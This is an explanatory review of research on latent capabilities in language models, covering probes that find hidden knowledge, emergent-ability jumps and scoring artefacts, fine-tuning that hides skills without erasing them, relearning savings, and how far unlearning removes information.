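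One way to judge that is to train the same probe on an untrained network. In Pythia-1B, a probe for the subject's number scored 45% before training and 97% at step 512, so nearly all of its success depended on what the model had learned in those 512 steps. The model seems to have had a latent capability to choose between "are" and "is" in these sentences. A general capability for agreement would require the same direction to work for other verbs and sentence types, and He and colleagues limit their claim to choices between two words.

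The test provides weaker evidence of a hidden capability when a probe on the untrained network already does well. He and colleagues also asked Pythia-6.9B which of two numbers was greater. At the end of training, a probe on its hidden states was almost always right, while the model's output favoured the right number only 63% of the time. But a probe on the untrained network scored 86%. That probe could have learned a value for each number from the labelled examples, since the same numbers appeared in training and test pairs. The gap between probe and output is therefore poor evidence that Pythia compares numbers internally and fails to express the result.

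### Gaps that remain in finished models

Most of the gaps that He and colleagues found on simple agreement closed early in training, but some on harder sentences never closed. For example, the correct verb after "The author that admires the senators" is "likes", not "like". In Pythia-1B, the accuracy of a probe for whether the subject ("author") is singular or plural rose from 56% before training to 100%, but the finished model gave the correct verb the higher probability in only 79% of cases.

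A late readout does not explain this. The best intermediate readout closed only about 15% of a similar gap in Pythia-6.9B. Even when the finished model gave the right verb a higher logit than the wrong one, some other word always had a higher logit than both.

The best-known examples of such gaps involve facts. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at those tokens ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method that used only the logits.

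They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. The gain in accuracy depended on the kind of mistake the model tended to make, and it was small when the model was usually right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or alternated between the two. These questions also had the most room for improvement, so the figures don't represent the gain on an average question.

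A probe trained on one dataset rarely outperformed a logit-based method on another, except when the two datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth rather than a single general one.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure hidden knowledge. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which a given method scores the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states gets a clearly higher share than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

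One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two right answers to rank ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Scoring method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right | 5 of 8 |
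| Probe on the hidden states | 8 of 8 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but its score of 0.465 meant the answer was still rated slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models, added the right answer if it had not come up, and used another language model to grade the answers. They trained the probes on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

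The probe beat every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its average relative advantage was 40%. For example, if the best output-based method ordered 50% of pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean the probe ordered 70% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

Gekhman and colleagues found that on 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck, because a random ranking would put the right answer first a fifth of the time when there are four wrong answers, though only rarely when there are many.

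Hidden knowledge was hard to turn into better answers. This is how often the three models were right on average, depending on how the researchers chose the answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| The probe's choice from 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The probe improved accuracy by only 2.5 points when it had to choose from the model's own answers. Most of the possible gain required someone to supply the right answer first. In such cases the model can help recognise a fact, which is a weaker capability than recalling it.

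### Simpler explanations for hidden knowledge

A model's logits can distinguish two kinds of input even when it gives the same answer for both. Suppose the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals −3 for plural subjects and −7 for singular ones. The difference is higher for plurals but always negative, so the model always picks "is". Adding 5 to the difference would make every answer correct.

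Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found this problem in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" gave the correct ranking 89% of the time, so most of the information had passed through the readout even though the answers did not reflect it.

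Subtracting one fixed number from that difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the number using different logical structures from the ones they tested it on. Putting four solved examples in the prompt gave almost the same result, mostly because the examples also moved the logits back to where "yes" and "no" were about equally common. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's lead over the logits shrank from about 8 percentage points to less than one.

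Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish three reasons for a model to answer at chance. The logits may rank the answers well but be shifted to one side, as in the small Qwen model. The hidden states may contain the answer along a direction that the readout misses, as in Pythia-6.9B at step 512. Or no probe may find the answer, in which case there is no latent ability to elicit. When they asked the small Qwen model to follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid, neither the logits nor a probe did much better than chance.

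They conclude that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their experiments support this for yes-or-no questions about logic, but a shifted threshold cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Those results depend on how each method ranks the answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking.

A more serious concern for that study is that the probe was trained on labelled answers and the output-based methods were not. Part of the probe's lead may therefore come from detecting general signs of a good answer. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they asked models to write their own conclusions. A classifier that used only ten visible features, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes. But many of the wrong answers in that test were unfinished fragments, which are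 easier to spot than the wrong name of a manufacturer.

Another way to check is to train the probe on a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. Over all questions, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. The probes may only have been detecting hard questions. But the models were also both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a sign that one model knew the answer would usually predict the other's success too.

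To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's, which was consistent across three models and three datasets and grew in the later layers. So the probes were detecting something specific to what each model could recall. On mathematics problems, the other model's hidden states still did just as well.

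## Sudden jumps in scores

A model's score on a task can stay near zero for most of training and then rise sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The model may have gained the capability at that point. It may also have had the capability for some time without showing it, for example because its readout had not yet learned to use what earlier layers computed. Or it may have been improving steadily under a scoring rule that gave no credit for partial progress.

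### Emergent abilities

The debate about such jumps began with comparisons between models of different sizes, rather than between checkpoints of one model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of cases. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

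Model size alone did not determine when scores jumped. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models stayed close to it. Failure at the largest available size also did not reliably predict how larger models would perform. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. A larger PaLM model later succeeded without the changes they had proposed.

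In these comparisons, an ability counted as present once the score rose well above chance, so it was defined by observed behaviour. Wei and colleagues noted that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look sudden. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation at best, partly because multiple-choice scores jumped too.

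### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule explains many of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is *p*¹⁰.

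| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but most of the gain in exact matches comes at the end. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% would score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time.

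Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, instead of by exact match, the jumps became smooth improvements. With exact match and many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigned the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise.

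That second rule helps to answer the objection about multiple-choice tests. Suppose the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 while the probability of one wrong answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss on the right answer drops from 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy stays at zero because the wrong answer still ranks first. A slight shift then takes the score on that question from zero to one. Before that shift, a tester who sampled answers instead of taking the top one would already have seen the right answer 45% of the time. The score on a whole test jumps only if the right answer moves into first place on many questions at about the same time. Otherwise, accuracy rises gradually even under an all-or-nothing rule.

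Averaging can also produce a jump. Zhilin Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if a model gets worse at a test's easy questions while improving on its hard ones, the average score can stay flat and then suddenly rise.

A model's score can rise smoothly under partial credit before the model can do the task. With a 0.6 chance of getting each token right, the model in the table has part of the ability it needs, but it writes a correct ten-token answer only about once in 165 attempts, which is hardly a latent capability to write such answers.

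Partial credit can also hide a real jump. A model might add 40-digit numbers correctly except for one digit, which it always gets wrong because it has not learned one step. Its exact-match score would be zero, even though it gets 97.5% of digits right. Learning the missing step would raise exact matches to 100% but accuracy per digit by only 2.5 points. The *p*¹⁰ formula does not cover this case because it treats errors as independent, an assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. They also limit their conclusion to some previously claimed abilities and don't deny that language models can have emergent ones.

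### Jumps that survive partial credit

Some jumps remain when researchers switch to continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, and measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps in the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

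Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-Bench with a score that divides the total improvement by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step, of 70 points, looks like a jump.

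Even a jump in probability may not mean that the model has just learned the subject being tested. To do well on MMLU, a model has to have learned both the subject and how to answer in the multiple-choice format. If it learns the subject gradually and the format suddenly, the probability of the right option will jump when it learns the format, because it can then apply what it had already learned about the subject.

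### Runs that differ only in random seed

Plots of score against model size usually show one training run per size. A second run with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, might score quite differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

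A split like this can make a gradual trend look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. A researcher who trains one model per size might well see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability first appears at the third size. The averages over many runs would be about 14%, 39%, 65% and 86%. In the addition experiment, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success as the networks grew, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

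The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst digit of each sum and averaged it over all the sums, so the split was not just a product of exact-match scoring. They chose the worst digit because errors were rare and an average over all the digits would have hidden them, as in the example of the missing step.

There was also a real threshold, at a smaller network size than a single run would suggest. Successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, in three-layer networks, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, every one-layer network, whatever its width, was nearly perfect on sequences of the lengths it had trained on but failed on sequences twice as long.

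In some runs, the network fails because it learns a different rule. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The test included sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the first rule gives proper English. In one setting with 80 seeds, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The networks at 0% had learned the second rule and applied it consistently. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule fully.

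The result for a real language model is harder to interpret. Training one from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its readout with random weights, and trained 80 copies on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. The copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more, and their losses split too. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the copies near zero were not producing valid options. The groups differed mainly in answer format. All the copies started with the same earlier layers, so the failed ones may have retained much of the same knowledge without being able to express it.

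### The moment an attention pattern forms

Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden acquisition within single training runs. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. The tasks included continuing a repeated string of numbers, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence was about to name. For each run, they found the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the right token first.

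All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to complete the number string, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size succeeded at very different times. The top-choice rule does not explain the jumps, because the probability of the right token also stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

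When the score jumped, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly across the number string developed specific patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the number the model had to copy. The model needed both patterns, which is why imposing the later patterns on the previous checkpoint, as described earlier, worked better with many heads than with one.

Each of these tests used a single prompt, and scores on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times. An average over many prompts could therefore rise smoothly even if the model learned to answer each one suddenly. The model seemed to use some of the same heads for different prompts. In seven of the 410-million-parameter runs, the most influential heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that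 a model may learn a method once but learn separately when to apply it.

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so they also trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on a fixed set of input bits. When each output depended on three of 16 input bits, the loss fell in sudden drops. They examined one drop and found that it occurred just as two attention heads began attending to the relevant inputs for a single output bit. When they biased the attention towards the right inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 input bits and without this bias, networks almost always failed to learn within 10,000 training steps, except when each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

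Adding attention heads improved learning, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger Pythia models succeed earlier and more often. But the language models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so something else may limit a skill like multi-step reasoning.

### The checkpoint just before a jump

These explanations make different predictions about the last checkpoint before a score rises.

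| What happens at the jump | Partial credit just before | Light elicitation just before |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress crosses a scoring threshold | Already rising | May improve an unfinished skill |
| An existing capability becomes visible | May still be flat | Works |
| The capability arrives | Flat | Finds nothing to elicit |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same jump. For example, a model might learn the parts of a skill gradually and then combine them suddenly, while being scored on a test that gives no credit for the parts alone.

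GPT-3's arithmetic looks like steady progress crossing a threshold, since partial credit rose smoothly with size. For other tasks, Snell and colleagues came close to running the elicitation test. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including many that scored at chance when prompted with a few examples. They described the scores with a bent line:

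score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

*L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, *B* is the score before the rise, and *A* is how steep the rise is. Fine-tuning raised *E*, so the score started to rise in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples raised *E* further.

Suppose *E* is 2.0 with prompting and 2.2 after fine-tuning. Checkpoints with losses of 2.1 and 2.3 both score at chance when prompted. After the same fine-tuning, the one at 2.1 beats chance and the one at 2.3 does not. Pretraining had already given the two checkpoints different capabilities, even though their prompted scores were equal.

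The shift was regular enough to use for prediction. Snell and colleagues measured how *E* changed with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extended the trend down to the handful that fit in a prompt. On four benchmarks, this predicted the start of the ordinary jump to within 0.1 units of loss. In some cases, they could make the prediction using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the jump.

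It is less clear that the fine-tuning only elicited a skill the model already had. The smallest training sets that produced a visible rise in scores often had a few hundred examples, and the full sets were larger, so the model may have learned part of the skill from the examples. Measuring how much information the examples supplied, as Donoway and colleagues propose, could help settle this.

The Pythia jumps look more like the model gaining new capabilities, because the probability of the right token was still very low one checkpoint earlier. Briefly fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint on a few other number strings would be a fairer test of whether it had a latent capability, since the transplanted attention patterns may have supplied what was missing. The one-layer counting networks are more likely to have had no latent capability, since they never succeeded on the longer sequences with any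 seed or width tested.

Failed seeds could also serve as controls, because a failed run can have the same model size, training data and number of steps as a successful one. If a few solved examples were enough to make the failed model succeed, it probably already had the capability but wasn't expressing it.

### Jumps that reverse

Looking for the first success makes sense only if the model keeps succeeding afterwards. Baherwani and colleagues found that it did on their tasks. But Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that scores repeatedly collapsed and recovered when prompts contained a misleading pattern. One type of prompt contained solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B, an openly available model, got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after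 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

The collapse probably happened because the tendency to continue a sequence temporarily outweighed the ability to subtract, much as memorised answers outweigh a general method in grokking. The model is unlikely to have lost that ability, since its scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, including maths word problems, stayed stable throughout pretraining. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the collapse either, because the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting wrong one also swung.

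Brief noise does not explain the swings either, since one further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the problem without removing it. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which dominate. In a small experiment, they continued training a checkpoint on data chosen to favour one or the other, and its behaviour settled in the intended direction.

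To a team that had saved only the checkpoints at 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens, the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly, even though the model had already shown it at 2.17 trillion.

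## Fine-tuning that hides a capability without removing it

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. Researchers call a severe drop *catastrophic forgetting*. Despite the name, the model may still have the old ability, because a small change in the weights can stop a model from using an ability without removing it.

Fine-tuning may change which task the model infers from a prompt. Suppose a French sentence with no instructions could call for a French continuation or an English translation, and a base model favours the continuation by nine to one. If fine-tuning on translations multiplies the odds of translating by 100, the model will translate about 92% of the time. In a test of French writing that used such prompts, the rate of French continuations would fall from 90% to 8%, even if the model could write French as well as before. A clearer prompt that raised the odds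 of continuing 100-fold would restore the old behaviour.

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed this explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). If they are right, a different prompt should sometimes bring back a lost capability. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that this happens.

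Fine-tuning can also alter a late step of the computation and leave the earlier steps in place. The network still computes the old answer, but the altered step turns it into something else. In that case, rewording the prompt may not recover the old answer.

### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for late changes of this kind. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to count a given letter in a string, and the letter was nearly always *a*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding 1.

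The networks quickly got worse at counting *a*. But after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made them better at counting *a* and worse at the new task. The researchers picked those neurons for their effect on the old task, but deleting so few could hardly have created the ability to count. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the hidden states. Jain and colleagues call a small, localised change on top of an existing capability a *wrapper*.

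Retraining gave a more mixed result. The fine-tuned networks could count *a* perfectly again after about 3,000 steps, while networks originally trained to count *b* needed 4,500 and succeeded only with a larger learning rate. Networks that had more training on *b* before fine-tuning recovered much faster, within 100 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers ran a similar test on language models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen a story with a twist. One of the fine-tuning methods brought twists down to the control's level, as judged by another language model:

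| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to stop | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. However, all six versions of fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues tried were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

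### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts with a chat model that refused every harmful request in a test, then stopped refusing after a little further training. Training it on ten refusals brought its score back to about 99%. The effects of extensive safety training seemed unlikely to vanish and return so quickly.

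"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" proposes that performance on a task depends on both underlying knowledge and *task alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. *Spurious forgetting* is a drop in performance caused by a loss of task alignment rather than of knowledge.

To separate the two, they trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

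For each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The first half didn't contain the answers to the second, so a copy could do well only if it still stored them. The copies answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly throughout those 150 steps and 96% at the end of the fine-tuning. If anything, these figures understate how much knowledge survived, because the copies had to get the whole answer right, while the ordinary test checked only its first token.

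Changes in the lower layers seemed to cause much of the drop in accuracy on the old questions. Keeping those layers fixed during fine-tuning raised final accuracy on these questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tried reached at most 22%. Even with the best method, the model got more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

Palit and colleagues found that this kind of forgetting can reverse without retraining on the old material. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers, such as cities, into two lists. One group of people the model had already learned about had answers from the first list, and all the new people had answers from the second. As the model trained on the new people, its recall of that earlier group collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined.

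Early in fine-tuning, the easiest thing to learn about the new people is that their answers come from the second list of cities. Training therefore raises the logits of every city on that list, even when the question is about someone else. Suppose someone the model learned about before fine-tuning comes from Boston, and the model gives Boston a logit of 6, Chicago 3 and Denver 1. Only Denver is on the second list. If training adds 7 to every city on that list, Denver rises to 8 and becomes the model's answer. Boston's logit is still higher than Chicago's, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes this person from others, and subtracting the 7 would restore the right answer.

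Palit and colleagues did this subtraction in a trained network, using the average change in the logits across old facts of the same type. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They attribute the natural recovery to the network's *normalisation*, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed size, so a large shift shared by all the facts leaves less room for the details of each one. Once the model has learned the details of the new people, the shift interferes, and training reverses it.

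Lost recall doesn't always return during fine-tuning. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered when the new material described invented people with random attributes, but it never recovered when the material described real products and their makers. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues suspect that the shared shift stays useful for products because the kind of product helps predict the kind of maker. However, the two sets of facts differed in other ways too, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. Still, the product result shows that a model with a low score can retain hidden knowledge even if the score never rises again during fine-tuning.

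### Relearning speed as a test

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. The same comparison works for networks:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps for a model that never had the capability)

If a model regains a capability in 200 steps and a model that never had it needs 1,000, the savings are 80%. This comparison is valid only if both models have the same training data, method and target score. The savings also depend on how often the model has learned the task before. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks needed less retraining each time they returned to an old task.

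Choosing the control is the hard part of testing whether a capability survives fine-tuning. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on German and then switched them to French, to imitate children who lose contact with their first language when they are adopted abroad. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers scrambled the model's input (25.4%). The models later relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French. Learning any two languages could explain part of that lead, so the researchers also compared them with models that had switched from English to French. The models first trained on German still needed 12.8% fewer steps.

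With a saving of 14%, the models still had to repeat about 86% of the work. The traces of German were mostly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, and training on French had largely overwritten the layers above. When the researchers swapped the lowest layers with those of a French-only model, much of the advantage disappeared. Faster relearning shows that something useful survived, but it may be far less than the whole capability.

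Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the test to single invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model had learned a fact, a second had seen the same name and answer but never together, and a third had learned a wrong answer to the same question. After all three had trained on other material, the first learned the fact faster than the second, but the third was not detectably faster than the second. Familiarity with the name, the answer or the question therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. Zhou estimates that restoring a previously learned fact took about 18% less training than learning one from scratch.

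The first version had only partly forgotten the fact, so it also started ahead. Its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this, but a comparison is easier to interpret if both models start with the same behaviour.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the first to imitate the second until their outputs were nearly identical in both languages. When both models were later trained on Korean, the one that had previously known it learned it much faster. A new network trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

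### What relearning shows about unlearning

*Machine unlearning* methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as private data or information that could help someone build a weapon. An obvious way to check whether the material is gone is to compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly a copy that never saw it would learn it, but for a large model there is usually no such copy. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that without a reliable baseline, nobody can say how few training steps would show that the model still had the information.

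They avoided the problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining didn't cover. A model that has unlearned many historical dates may no longer give 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded. The model can't work out the year from the dates of other events. If it answers such questions correctly after retraining on other dates, the information must have survived in its weights.

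Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, with settings that did little damage to other abilities. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. If the original scored 80%, for example, they scored at least 70%. Unlearning had therefore left most of the information in the models.

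The result was different for invented birthdays that the model learned in fine-tuning. Two of the three methods left it with less than 35% of the original model's accuracy, and guessing among the four options would give at least 25% of that accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning on facts changes the weights only superficially, which makes the changes easier to reverse. Tests that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

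The test could miss information if a model hid each fact separately, because recovering some facts would not expose the others. To measure this effect, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays but not others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining it on some of them raised its accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%. So the test can detect fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

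Even unrelated training can undo unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased concepts came back in small networks after fine-tuning on other concepts. The weights moved almost directly back along the path they had taken during erasure, which suggests the new training mainly reversed the erasure.

### When training does erase a capability

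Fine-tuning can first hide a capability and then, if it continues long enough, destroy it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar with six ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The networks soon almost stopped producing the other three, but for much longer they could still interpret those expansions in a prompt and predict what came next. After orders of magnitude more steps, they began to lose that ability too.

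The two losses have different causes. Fine-tuning pushes the weights consistently towards the new behaviour, so they move a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Random differences between batches of examples also push the weights around, but these pushes partly cancel, and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If η is the learning rate, the number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore:

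consistent push: proportional to 1/η

random pushes: proportional to 1/η²

Halving the learning rate should double the time it takes to hide a behaviour and quadruple the time it takes to lose the representation behind it. Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could also preserve the representation without slowing the change in behaviour.

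They saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered immediately if French text was added back to the training before those representations deteriorated, but it was much worse at relearning the language if the text was added back later. Luo and colleagues found only limited signs of the same pattern in larger models that write code.

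The effect of fine-tuning depends on its settings as well as its duration. Jain and colleagues built networks with a hand-designed counting procedure and found that fine-tuning with a small learning rate left the original attention pattern in place. A larger learning rate changed the pattern, but only when the shortcut of counting the old letter and adding 1 didn't work.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) use linear probes to tell the two kinds of loss apart in image classifiers. They call forgetting *shallow* if the network's output fails but a probe still works, and *deep* if the probe fails too. Mixing a few old examples into the new training prevented deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took many more. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

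Their analysis also shows how weight decay can erase what remains of an old feature. Once training no longer uses the feature, each step reduces its average strength by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. If that fraction is 0.00001, about 37% of the strength remains after 100,000 steps. But weight decay also stops newer features from growing large enough to mask the old ones, so overall it can either reduce or preserve the old features' influence.

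Unlearning can cause permanent losses too, though often by damaging the whole model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, put the language model Yi-6B through 100 rounds of unlearning with a method that raises the loss on the targeted text. They then briefly retrained it on that text. These are its accuracies with two learning rates, one six times the other:

| | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
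|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate, targeted text | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Lower rate, other text | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Higher rate, targeted text | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Higher rate, other text | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

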